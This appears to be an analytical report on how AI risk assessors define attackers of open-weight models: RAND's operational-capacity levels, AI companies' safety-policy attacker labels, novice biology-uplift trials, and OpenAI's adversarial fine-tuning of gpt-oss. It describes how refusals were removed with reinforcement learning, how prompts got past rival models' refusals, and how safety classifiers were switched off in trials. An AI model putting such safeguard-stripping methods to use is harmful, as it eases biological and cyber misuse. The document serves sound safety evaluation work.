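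Headcount matters less when a model's weights are public, because the 100 people in an OC4 operation include spies and specialists in physical operations who are no longer needed. More people can help a fine-tuner write and check training material only if they know the subject, so five virologists would help a team building a biology model more than fifty specialists in break-ins.

The value of expertise in information security depends on the intended harm. A skilled hacker who wants a model to write better attack software knows which tasks to train it on and can tell whether its answers work. The same person may be unable to judge the model's answers about growing a virus. The levels therefore apply better to cyberattacks than to biological or chemical weapons.

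Similarly, only some of an attacker's existing infrastructure helps with fine-tuning an open-weight model. Servers that disguise the origin of an attack do nothing for a training run on the attacker's own machine, and a state's ability to intercept communications does little. Legal cover could help, since a state team can work openly with laboratories and suppliers that a criminal would have to avoid. The most important infrastructure for fine-tuning is a stock of suitable chips, which RAND had no reason to include.

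Prior access no longer distinguishes attackers once a model is released, because everyone can get the same file. RAND placed insiders in OC3 alongside crime syndicates, which have far more money and security expertise, because insiders can reach sensitive material and because defending against the two costs about the same. Neither reason applies to a published model. But a senior AI researcher also knows how to train models and so would be a formidable fine-tuner, which the definition of OC3 does not take into account.

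### Four missing resources

The scale leaves out machine-learning skill, suitable training data, computing power for training, and knowledge of the harmful domain, all of which a capable fine-tuner needs. Budget partly accounts for computing power, though a university group may have free use of chips that would cost an outsider thousands of dollars. Money can also buy some data and skill, but two attackers with equal budgets may still differ greatly in all four.

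Two hypothetical attackers show how the ranking could change when a model is already published. The first is a ransomware gang of ten experienced hackers with $1 million and servers around the world. None of them has trained a model or studied biology. The second is a doctoral student in machine learning who has a university computing account and a friend in microbiology. Neither has ever broken into a computer. RAND's scale puts the gang in OC3 and the pair at or below OC1, which correctly reflects their ability to steal a model. But the pair may well be better at making a published model more dangerous in biology.

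RAND defined its levels for theft so that each includes everything below it. That rule does not hold for retraining a model, because a gang does not gain a student's skills by having more hackers. If an assessor simulates OC3 attackers with a team of security professionals and finds that they could not retrain a model, the assessor cannot conclude that everyone in OC1 would fail too.

A defender of the scale could reply that the gang can hire a student and a microbiologist. This objection probably succeeds at the top of the scale, since a state that commits 1,000 people and $1 billion can find whatever specialists it needs. It is weaker in the middle, because the gang has to know which specialists to look for, persuade them to join a criminal project, and trust them not to report it. Money makes this easier, but a group's level does not show whether it has recruited the specialists.

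RAND invites readers to choose the level that fits best and adapt it where their own attackers differ. Open weights require substantial adaptation. An assessor can keep the level's budget and length of time as rough guides to the size of a training run, and specify each of the four missing resources separately. Zhang, for example, gives domain knowledge its own rating in a six-attribute profile.

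### Borrowed levels in cyber-risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks, and borrows RAND's OC levels to describe the attackers. At OC1, an amateur with $1,000 and several days tries to deceive people, partly through business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a trusted contact to get a payment. One OC3 attacker is a group of about ten people that uses ransomware and seeks roughly $100,000 from each victim.

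The levels suit this purpose fairly well, because these attackers use AI to do the kind of work that RAND's definitions describe. The risk models do change one detail, allowing one to three people at OC2, which RAND defines as comparable to one person. RAND's 38 scores do not transfer, because they estimate how well an attacker can get closer to a technology company's weights. Estimating an amateur's chance of fooling an accounts department requires separate evidence.

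A safety claim can also be vague even when it defines the attacker precisely. RAND describes SL2 as a system that can "likely thwart" most OC2 efforts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' published safety policies, credits RAND with defining the attacker in numbers but points out that "likely" has no probability attached. A defence that stops 60 per cent of such attempts and one that stops 99 per cent might both qualify as SL2. The same assessment criticizes a company for promising only security "generally aligned" with SL2, which is even vaguer.

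### Google DeepMind and the attackers who gain most

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to decide how tightly to guard a model that could help with weapons. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. For such a model, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with additional measures.

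Google accepts that a theft or leak of the weights could be highly damaging, but part of its reasoning is that the low- and medium-resourced attackers who would gain the most CBRN uplift are unlikely to be a substantial theft threat at the level of OC3. A state laboratory might be able to steal the weights, but it already has experts and would gain less.

This argument is sensible for a closed model, except that a low-resourced attacker could use weights that someone else stole. An OC3 group or an angry employee could take the weights and post them online for anyone to use. Nevo and colleagues knew of at least one leading model that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Google's additional measures partly address this risk, because they target insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organization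 GovAI, notes that earlier versions of the framework had recommended only SL2 for misuse, and welcomes the change.

Google's reassurance depends on the attackers with the most to gain from a model being less able to steal it, but nobody needs to steal a model whose weights are published. Low- and medium-resourced attackers then become the group that most needs testing, because they have the most to gain and can get the model for free. The framework allows Google to publish the weights of a model at this threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. In that case, Google would learn almost nothing about the danger from an attacker's OC level, which rates their ability to steal the model.

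Google adopts the aims of RAND's security levels, such as stopping a certain class of attacker, but does not commit to RAND's lists of specific measures. It also applies the levels to risks from AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Google says in a note that RAND did not design the levels for this, but that they are the most helpful reference available.

### Stolen techniques and public models

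In July 2026 RAND extended the scale from the theft of model weights to the theft of techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training procedure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the five definitions from 2024 unchanged, including the headcounts and budgets. It expanded the list of theft methods to 44 and changed the security measures.

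Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time. They judged yes or no whether each method was feasible at each level, and their combined answers were converted into scores from 1 to 5. Some methods appeared feasible even for OC1, including planting faulty code in software the company uses. In 2024 the closest equivalent had scored only 1 at that level. The experts were judging the theft of something different and answered in a different form, so the change doesn't show that amateurs have improved.

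Know-how is often easier to steal than weights, because a set of weights may fill terabytes while a useful training trick may fit in a few sentences overheard at a party. But know-how is harder to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A thief without these might still sell the recipe to someone who has them.

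These are three of the four resources missing from the OC scale. RAND therefore recognizes that the ability to steal something and the ability to exploit it are separate, but it discusses the second in the text and leaves the levels unchanged. RAND sees exploitation as less of a difficulty for weights, since a thief can run or fine-tune a model without further research. That is true of running a model and of simple fine-tuning, but too strong for capability training, as the biology datasets of Wallace and colleagues showed.

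In the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that small teams or even individuals could strengthen publicly available models with cheap techniques applied after the main training. These include some of the most useful techniques, such as efficient ways to fine-tune a model or software that lets it use tools. An attacker might therefore download the weights legally and steal only the technique for improving them. The OC level would describe the theft, and the assessor would need to describe separately what the attacker could do with the technique.

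Because RAND kept the definitions unchanged, its budget limits also become outdated as training gets cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If fine-tuning had improved at that rate over the two years between the reports, the computing needed would have halved three times, and $10,000 in 2026 would buy fine-tuning that cost $80,000 in 2024. Nobody has shown that the rate applies to fine-tuning, and the cost also depends on chip prices. The limits may stay accurate longer for thieves, since better training methods don't make bribes cheaper.

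## Novices, experts and states in biosecurity studies and company policies, 2024 to 2026

RAND's levels describe how well an attacker can break into a company. Biosecurity researchers instead rank attackers by how much they know about making biological weapons. This knowledge of the harmful domain is one of the four resources missing from RAND's scale. Many AI companies describe attackers similarly in their safety policies, and two trials published in 2026 measured what people in the lowest tier can do with a language model.

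### Novices, sub-experts and experts

Zhang recounts that in 2014 the biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguished between novices, sub-experts and experts. A novice has a general education but no specific or practical expertise. A sub-expert, such as a university virologist with twenty years of publications, has advanced theoretical knowledge and training in a relevant discipline but has never helped to develop a weapon. An expert has both the theoretical knowledge and the practical experience.

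The upper boundary depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people struggle to put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins divides it into three types, and other researchers have applied the scheme to biological weapons. Weak tacit knowledge is what a person could write down but hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, such as a steady hand with a pipette. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group that works together, so a member who leaves can't take all of it. Ouagrham-Gormley identified tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes.

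If that is right, a language model should help a novice become something like a sub-expert more than it helps a sub-expert become an expert, because it mostly supplies text. But a commentary from the University of Cambridge suggests that AI could erode the barrier as laboratories automate and standardise their work. A machine that handles liquids needs correct instructions, which a model may be able to write.

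The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of test questions for language models, is built around three levels of increasingly hazardous knowledge: general knowledge of a field, expert knowledge of a discipline, and knowledge specific to weapons. An assessor can use such levels to see which level a model's answers reach. But written questions are a poor test of somatic knowledge (physical skill learned through practice) and communal knowledge (held by a group), so a high score doesn't show that a person with the model could do an expert's work.

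### Skill with AI models

A scale of biological knowledge does not measure whether an attacker can modify a model. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed both. It graded individuals and groups separately on four skills: AI research, training a large model from scratch, customizing an existing model, and biological research.

Customizing a model includes fine-tuning open weights. It makes sense to grade customization separately because fine-tuning costs much less than training from scratch. The doctoral student with a microbiologist friend would score well on customization and biology, while the ransomware gang would score badly on both, even though the gang ranks higher on RAND's scale. These four grades cover only skill, so an assessor would still have to specify the attacker's money, computing power and training data.

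### Attackers in twelve company policies

Many large AI developers publish safety policies that define dangerous levels of capability and the precautions each level triggers. Zhang collected every description of a CBRN or cyber attacker in twelve developers' policies as of 21 April 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either area. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, mentioned a person with "only introductory biology experience", but elsewhere just "a determined actor", which describes only motivation. Others graded attackers by resources, as Google did with its "low to medium resourced actors".

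OpenAI uses the word "novice" for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches the company's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives such people meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars deployment of a model at that level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, so the definition of a novice affects which models OpenAI can deploy. When OpenAI predicted in June 2025 that its models would soon reach the threshold, Fortune (2025) described novices as people with limited scientific knowledge, a wider group that could include someone with no technical training. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, found it unclear which capability the threshold covered.

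OpenAI still applies its High and Critical thresholds. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. It has also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with separate risk tiers for CBRN weapons.

Anthropic has changed its description of the more capable attacker several times. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). By the time of Zhang's survey, the policy referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised the threshold again in May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, describes a "well-resourced team". A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading universities.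 A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has kept its lower tier, people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

Microsoft defines some of its tiers by education, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, specifies a budget and a deadline for one attacker in its policy. The table lists these labels alongside the others.

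| Developer and date of policy | Attacker | What an assessor could check | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Education, once "basic" has a definition | Money, time, team size, relevant subjects |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "Moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Whether the team includes an expert, once "expert" has a definition | Money, time, team size |
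| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Rough budget, qualifications | Time, team size |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "Medium-skilled" attacker with a STEM education; "expert" with a PhD-level education | Education | Practical experience, money, time |
| Magic, July 2024 | "Talented" computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million for computing | Education, time, budget | "Talented" |

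### Labels an assessor could test

A label is testable if two assessors, working separately, would recruit or simulate roughly the same attacker. Magic's label comes closest, because an assessor could hire computer science students, give them three months and $1 million of computing, and see what they achieve. Magic defines the outcome less precisely than the attacker. It asks whether the student would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure but doesn't give a probability. The profile is also unusual, because the budget would put the student in RAND's OC3, alongside teams of ten experienced professionals.

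Anthropic's July wording is much easier to test than its April wording because the footnote gives a rough budget and a level of training. The adjectives mean little on their own. Anthropic calls a team with millions of dollars "well-resourced", but that budget falls within the range of OC4, which RAND describes as a leading institution's standard operation.

Degrees are easy to check but don't reliably show ability. Someone with a doctorate in computational biology, for example, may never have grown cells. Microsoft's "expert" has a PhD-level education in a related field. Ouagrham-Gormley would usually call that person a sub-expert, because her top tier is reserved for people with practical weapons experience. If two companies both report that a model gives little help to "experts", one may have studied people with that experience and the other people without it.

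A label such as "terrorists", which OpenAI uses, can't be tested without more detail, because it describes a motive and covers anyone from a lone teenager to an organization with its own laboratory.

The vagueness also undermines promises that Zhang quotes from the same policies. Microsoft says the resources it puts into elicitation should reflect those available to attackers, and OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what attackers would do. Staff can do this only if someone has decided how much money and time the attackers have.

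Major developers of open-weight models were largely missing from the survey. Zhang names MiniMax and DeepSeek as absent, and Moonshot AI was not among the twelve companies either. Zhang surveyed only companies with published policies, so these developers may have made assumptions about attackers in private. Outsiders can't examine those assumptions, and the developers can't withdraw a model they have released if the assumptions prove wrong.

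### The dispute over states

Experts disagree about whether assessors of open-weight models should worry about states. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, suggested in a 2024 interview with Tech Brew that states may not be the main concern because they could probably build their own models.

That argument works for the few governments that can build a leading model or order a domestic company to build one. It is weaker for a government that has a weapons laboratory and trained biologists but no AI industry. A programme with $5 million could not train a leading model from scratch, but it could fine-tune an open-weight one. Open weights would also let it work in secret, whereas a company that hosts a model can monitor what its users ask.

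Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February, assesses whether the model could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs", for example by designing new weapons, speeding up existing work or lowering technical barriers. Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule this out. Anthropic's own conclusion was slightly different, in that it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold but found the case "less clear" than it would have liked. It warned that a clear answer might soon be difficult or impossible to reach.

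The automated tests had become too easy to show that the model was below the threshold, so Anthropic relied on trials with people and on expert testers, which gave mixed evidence. In a creative biology trial, people with the model performed about twice as well as those without it, but the experts did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In a trial on virology protocols, people with the model made significantly fewer critical errors, but the model's mistakes still led to protocols that would not have worked. The expert testers found the model useful for summarizing research and brainstorming, but not consistently useful for novel problems. They also noticed that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence.

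Anthropic acknowledged that its understanding of attackers was limited, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Secrecy caused the same difficulty for OpenAI with GPT-2 and for RAND with its upper levels. For these trials, Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.6 without its safeguards, which is close to what an attacker gets from anti-refusal training. It did not describe any further training to improve the model's ability at weapons work.

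The first argument therefore justifies leaving out only states that have an equally capable model. An assessor who leaves out all states also leaves out teams of trained scientists with a few million dollars, and the evidence from Opus 4.6 is uncertain for such teams. Open-weight developers may face the same question soon after closed ones, since the research institute Epoch AI has estimated that open models trail the best closed models by six months to a year.

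### Novices in a laboratory

There is more direct evidence for the lowest tier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people who worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so many would fit OpenAI's definition of a novice.

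The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Five tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Participants had some choice about which tasks to attempt, but they had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

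The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). That difference is far too small to show whether the models helped or hindered, since two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order.

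Language models appeared to help most with growing cells. In the group with models, 53 people succeeded, compared with 42 in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the last four tasks. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe in text.

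Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of people to finish without models and 40 per cent with them. Far fewer did, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have somewhat reduced success or greatly increased it.

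The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, who would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and link the separate tasks into one process.

### Novices on written and computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the study by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities that found a fourfold gain. It used eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer, and included no laboratory work. (The first author is Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, not the James Zhang who surveyed the policies.) Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating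 between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each.

With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, an increase of about three and a half times. The published figure of 4.16 is larger because it is an odds ratio. The odds rose from one right answer for every 19 wrong to about one for every five wrong.

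The questions were hard even for experts. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, novices without them 5.1 per cent, and experts with only the internet 22.2 per cent. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices' scores on the virology test came from only ten people, so the result doesn't establish that a novice with a model generally knows more than a virologist.

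The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, scoring 49.2 per cent against 25.3 per cent on a molecular biology test. A novice may discard a correct answer or fail to ask the right question, so a model's own test score can overstate what someone in the lowest tier would get from it. On a long virology problem, where both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, the models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of a model's usual help on such a problem comes from finding the right source.

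Several of these participants were new to biology but had already evaluated language models or practised writing prompts, whereas Hong and colleagues gave everyone the same four-hour introduction. People labelled "novices" can therefore differ in how likely they are to get a useful answer, so the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had good reason to grade AI skill separately from biology.

Together, the trials suggest that models close the gap in written knowledge faster than in laboratory work, as the idea of tacit knowledge would predict. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed. Neither trial gave models to trained biologists. Hong and colleagues point out that people who know the field can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, sub-experts may gain more than novices, and results from the lowest tier may not show the worst case.

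### Models that nobody had retrained

Participants in both trials used closed models as the companies had trained them, on the companies' own servers, so neither trial tested a maliciously fine-tuned model. In the laboratory trial, the companies' safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers, were off. This removed one obstacle to misuse, much as anti-refusal training removes a model's refusals, but it did not add to the models' knowledge of biology.

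In the computer-based study, an analysis of written comments found that 89.6 per cent of the people with models mentioned no difficulty getting past the safeguards, though some of them may still have had difficulty. If roughly that share had none, removing refusals would have helped these novices little, because refusals rarely stopped them.

Capability training might have changed the results more. Wrong DNA sequences held people back in the laboratory, and training on specialised data could reduce such errors. Hong and colleagues mention a newer biology system, Biomni Lab, that makes significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis. They caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. A novice who could not do capability training could still benefit from it if a more skilled group published the retrained weights.

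To measure how much a model fine-tuned by a capable team helps novices, an assessor would need a third group of novices who use such a model. The laboratory trial took eight weeks with two groups and had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. An open-weight developer would have to finish a larger trial before release, and would first have to decide how much skill and money to give the team that fine-tunes the model.

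## The well-funded attacker simulated for gpt-oss, 2025

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, OpenAI had its staff act as a skilled, well-funded attacker and fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this approach seriously flawed because a determined attacker may modify the model before using it.

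OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the company's High threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also asked whether releasing the model would noticeably raise what the best freely available models could do in biology.

### What the attacker had and lacked

Wallace and colleagues describe a single attacker who understands machine learning, has strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, can collect training data in the dangerous field, and can spend seven figures in US dollars on computing time. The attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

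This description covers machine-learning skill, training data and computing power, three of the four resources that RAND's levels leave out. Readers must infer the fourth, knowledge of the harmful domain, from the attacker's ability to collect data. Wallace and colleagues don't give a headcount or deadline.

Budget alone does not set a firm upper boundary for the tier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2.50 an hour, the rate in the earlier examples, that comes to $5.25 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker with $1 million could not afford such a run. One with $8 million could pay for the chips, but would still need the expertise, and money for data and failed experiments. The boundary therefore depends mainly on expertise. Rival laboratories and states that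 could build their own models lie above it, so OpenAI's "worst case" leaves out the strongest attackers, who also have the least need of gpt-oss.

OpenAI's staff had some advantages that an outsider with the same budget would lack. They used the company's own reinforcement-learning software, its in-house biology data and o3, one of its closed models. Wallace and colleagues do not report how many chip-hours their training runs took, so readers can't check whether the staff used close to the budget they assumed for the attacker.

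### How OpenAI retrained the model

OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell almost to zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to search the web while solving problems, because it had found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. It combined public and in-house biology questions with a new set of laboratory protocols in which o3 had inserted mistakes. The model practised finding these mistakes, the skill in which it had been furthest behind human experts in early experiments.

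For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which a player typically breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The model worked with standard security tools and could search the web, except for sites that held the solutions.

### Biology results

OpenAI ran four main biology tests. One uses multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and another asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. ProtocolQA asks the model to correct errors in published laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench does the same with protocols that scientists have used themselves and that are not available online. The table gives scores in per cent.

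| Test | gpt-oss before fine-tuning | gpt-oss after fine-tuning | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 63 (strong individual); 80 (consensus) |
| Long answers | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 42 (median); 54 (consensus) |
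| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 36.4 (strong individual) |

A "strong individual" is an expert at the 80th percentile of those tested, and "consensus" is the score of the experts' pooled answers.

The fine-tuned model trailed o3 on all four tests, by half a point on the long answers and by 11 points on ProtocolQA. On tacit knowledge, Zhang reports that o3 led by 1.2 points. Wallace and colleagues' chart also shows o3 ahead, although they write that the fine-tuned model beat it by a point.

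OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold in biology, so if the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should be below the threshold too. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and reached that conclusion. The argument depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly and on the four tests capturing what a novice would need. OpenAI's closed models were also getting close to the threshold, and in July 2025 the company had treated a newer one, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

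The fine-tuning achieved less than the budget might suggest. The largest gain, on the long answers, came mainly from the model no longer refusing. On the two protocol tests, where refusals were not a problem, scores rose by only 1.7 and 2.7 points. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. A team with millions of dollars may therefore have had little advantage on these tests over a hobbyist who removed the refusals and connected the model to a web browser.

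The small gains have two plausible explanations, with different implications for the tiers. Wallace and colleagues had expected only targeted improvements, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release. If that is the reason, more money would not have helped an attacker much. But they also describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete, and an attacker with better data might have achieved larger gains. OpenAI's results don't show which explanation is right.

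### Comparison with other open models

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge. Its score on the long answers did not differ reliably from those of the three rival open models. It did clearly better on TroubleshootingBench, leading the best of them by 7.3 points, or about four of the 52 questions. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the freely available biological capability but would not significantly advance it.

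OpenAI did not fine-tune the three rivals or give them the same tools, and only used specially written prompts to get past their refusals on the long answers. Their scores therefore understate how capable an attacker could make them. This supports OpenAI's conclusion, because even a heavily retrained gpt-oss was only moderately better than the rivals were without retraining. But the table can't show which model would be the most dangerous after fine-tuning, or whether a retrained Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 would stay below the High threshold.

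The conclusion also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the other two models came out during the assessment. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than R1-0528 with browsing, so it would have looked like a modest advance if R1-0528 had been the only comparison. OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that the newer models were competitive with gpt-oss. The estimate of marginal risk fell because other companies had released stronger models.

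### Cyber-security results

Fine-tuning helped even less with cyberattacks. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the retrained model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on each of five simulated computer networks. No model completed an attack on any of the networks without help.

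Removing refusals and training the model to browse had mattered in biology but made little difference here. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to use it 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Staff also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

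An attacker can also try again. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and Wallace and colleagues estimated how the results would change with more. They modelled the share of challenges solved in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α reflects how much repeated attempts fail in the same way. If p is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent (α = 1), 12 attempts solve 72 per cent of the challenges. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, they solve only 31 per cent.

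OpenAI estimated from its test results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. A well-resourced attacker might manage that many while searching open-source code for flaws on private machines. An attacker trying to stay hidden would probably not make hundreds of attempts on a live system. The number of attempts an assessor should allow therefore depends on where the attacker works as well as on budget.

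These results describe the models of 2025. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. Removing refusals from an open-weight model with such abilities could be dangerous even if further training did not make it more capable.

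### A top-tier team and a novice user

OpenAI's biology assessment combined two attacker tiers. A team with expertise and millions of dollars retrained gpt-oss, but the threshold concerned how much the resulting model would help a novice with only a basic technical background. In effect, OpenAI assessed what would happen if a strong team gave its retrained model to such a novice.

This gives an upper estimate for novices who do their own fine-tuning, because they are unlikely to produce a more capable model than OpenAI's staff did. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about their biology datasets. Novices may also get less out of a model than its test score suggests, as happened in one of the trials described earlier. If OpenAI's version would not help novices enough to reach the threshold, a version they fine-tuned themselves should not either.

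The estimate fails if an attacker stronger than the one OpenAI simulated publishes a retrained model, because a novice could then download a more capable version than OpenAI tested. Methods also improve after a release, while the weights stay available. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools, and they mention more elaborate software that divides a task among several copies of a model. They also did not try adding back the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. A comparison with o4-mini, a closed model whose training data contained about twice as much biology, suggested that extra texts might not bring quick gains, but Wallace and colleagues still list further pre-training among the methods that could raise the model's capabilities.

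The tests might also miss some of the help that novices need. No novices took part, and most of the questions were harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon. A model that scores below experts at correcting protocols might still help a beginner by explaining basic techniques or suggesting what to do next. The comparison with o3 partly addresses this, but only if o3 was no more helpful to novices in these ways than OpenAI assumed.

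For cyberattacks, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to do more of what they already do. These attackers could supply skill that the model lacks, for instance by taking over when it gets stuck. OpenAI tested the model working alone, so the results are not an upper estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve with it.

### METR's review

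OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They received details of the training data and an early draft of the study, with preliminary results for a fine-tuned o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study but did not change its conclusions.

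METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine, although METR's table lists eight. In response, OpenAI replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance and added the protocols with planted mistakes to the training data. It also published graphs showing whether repeated attempts improved the scores.

One of METR's urgent recommendations was that OpenAI clarify its assumptions about the computing power, machine-learning expertise and data available to low-resource actors. OpenAI reported that it had added this to the paper and left cost estimates for later. METR counted the recommendation as implemented and pointed to the section on the attacker. But that section describes only the attacker with a seven-figure budget. It doesn't specify a weaker attacker's budget, skill or data, so readers can't tell what OpenAI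 thought a hobbyist with $500 could do. The closest the paper comes is a footnote about the expertise a novice would probably lack.

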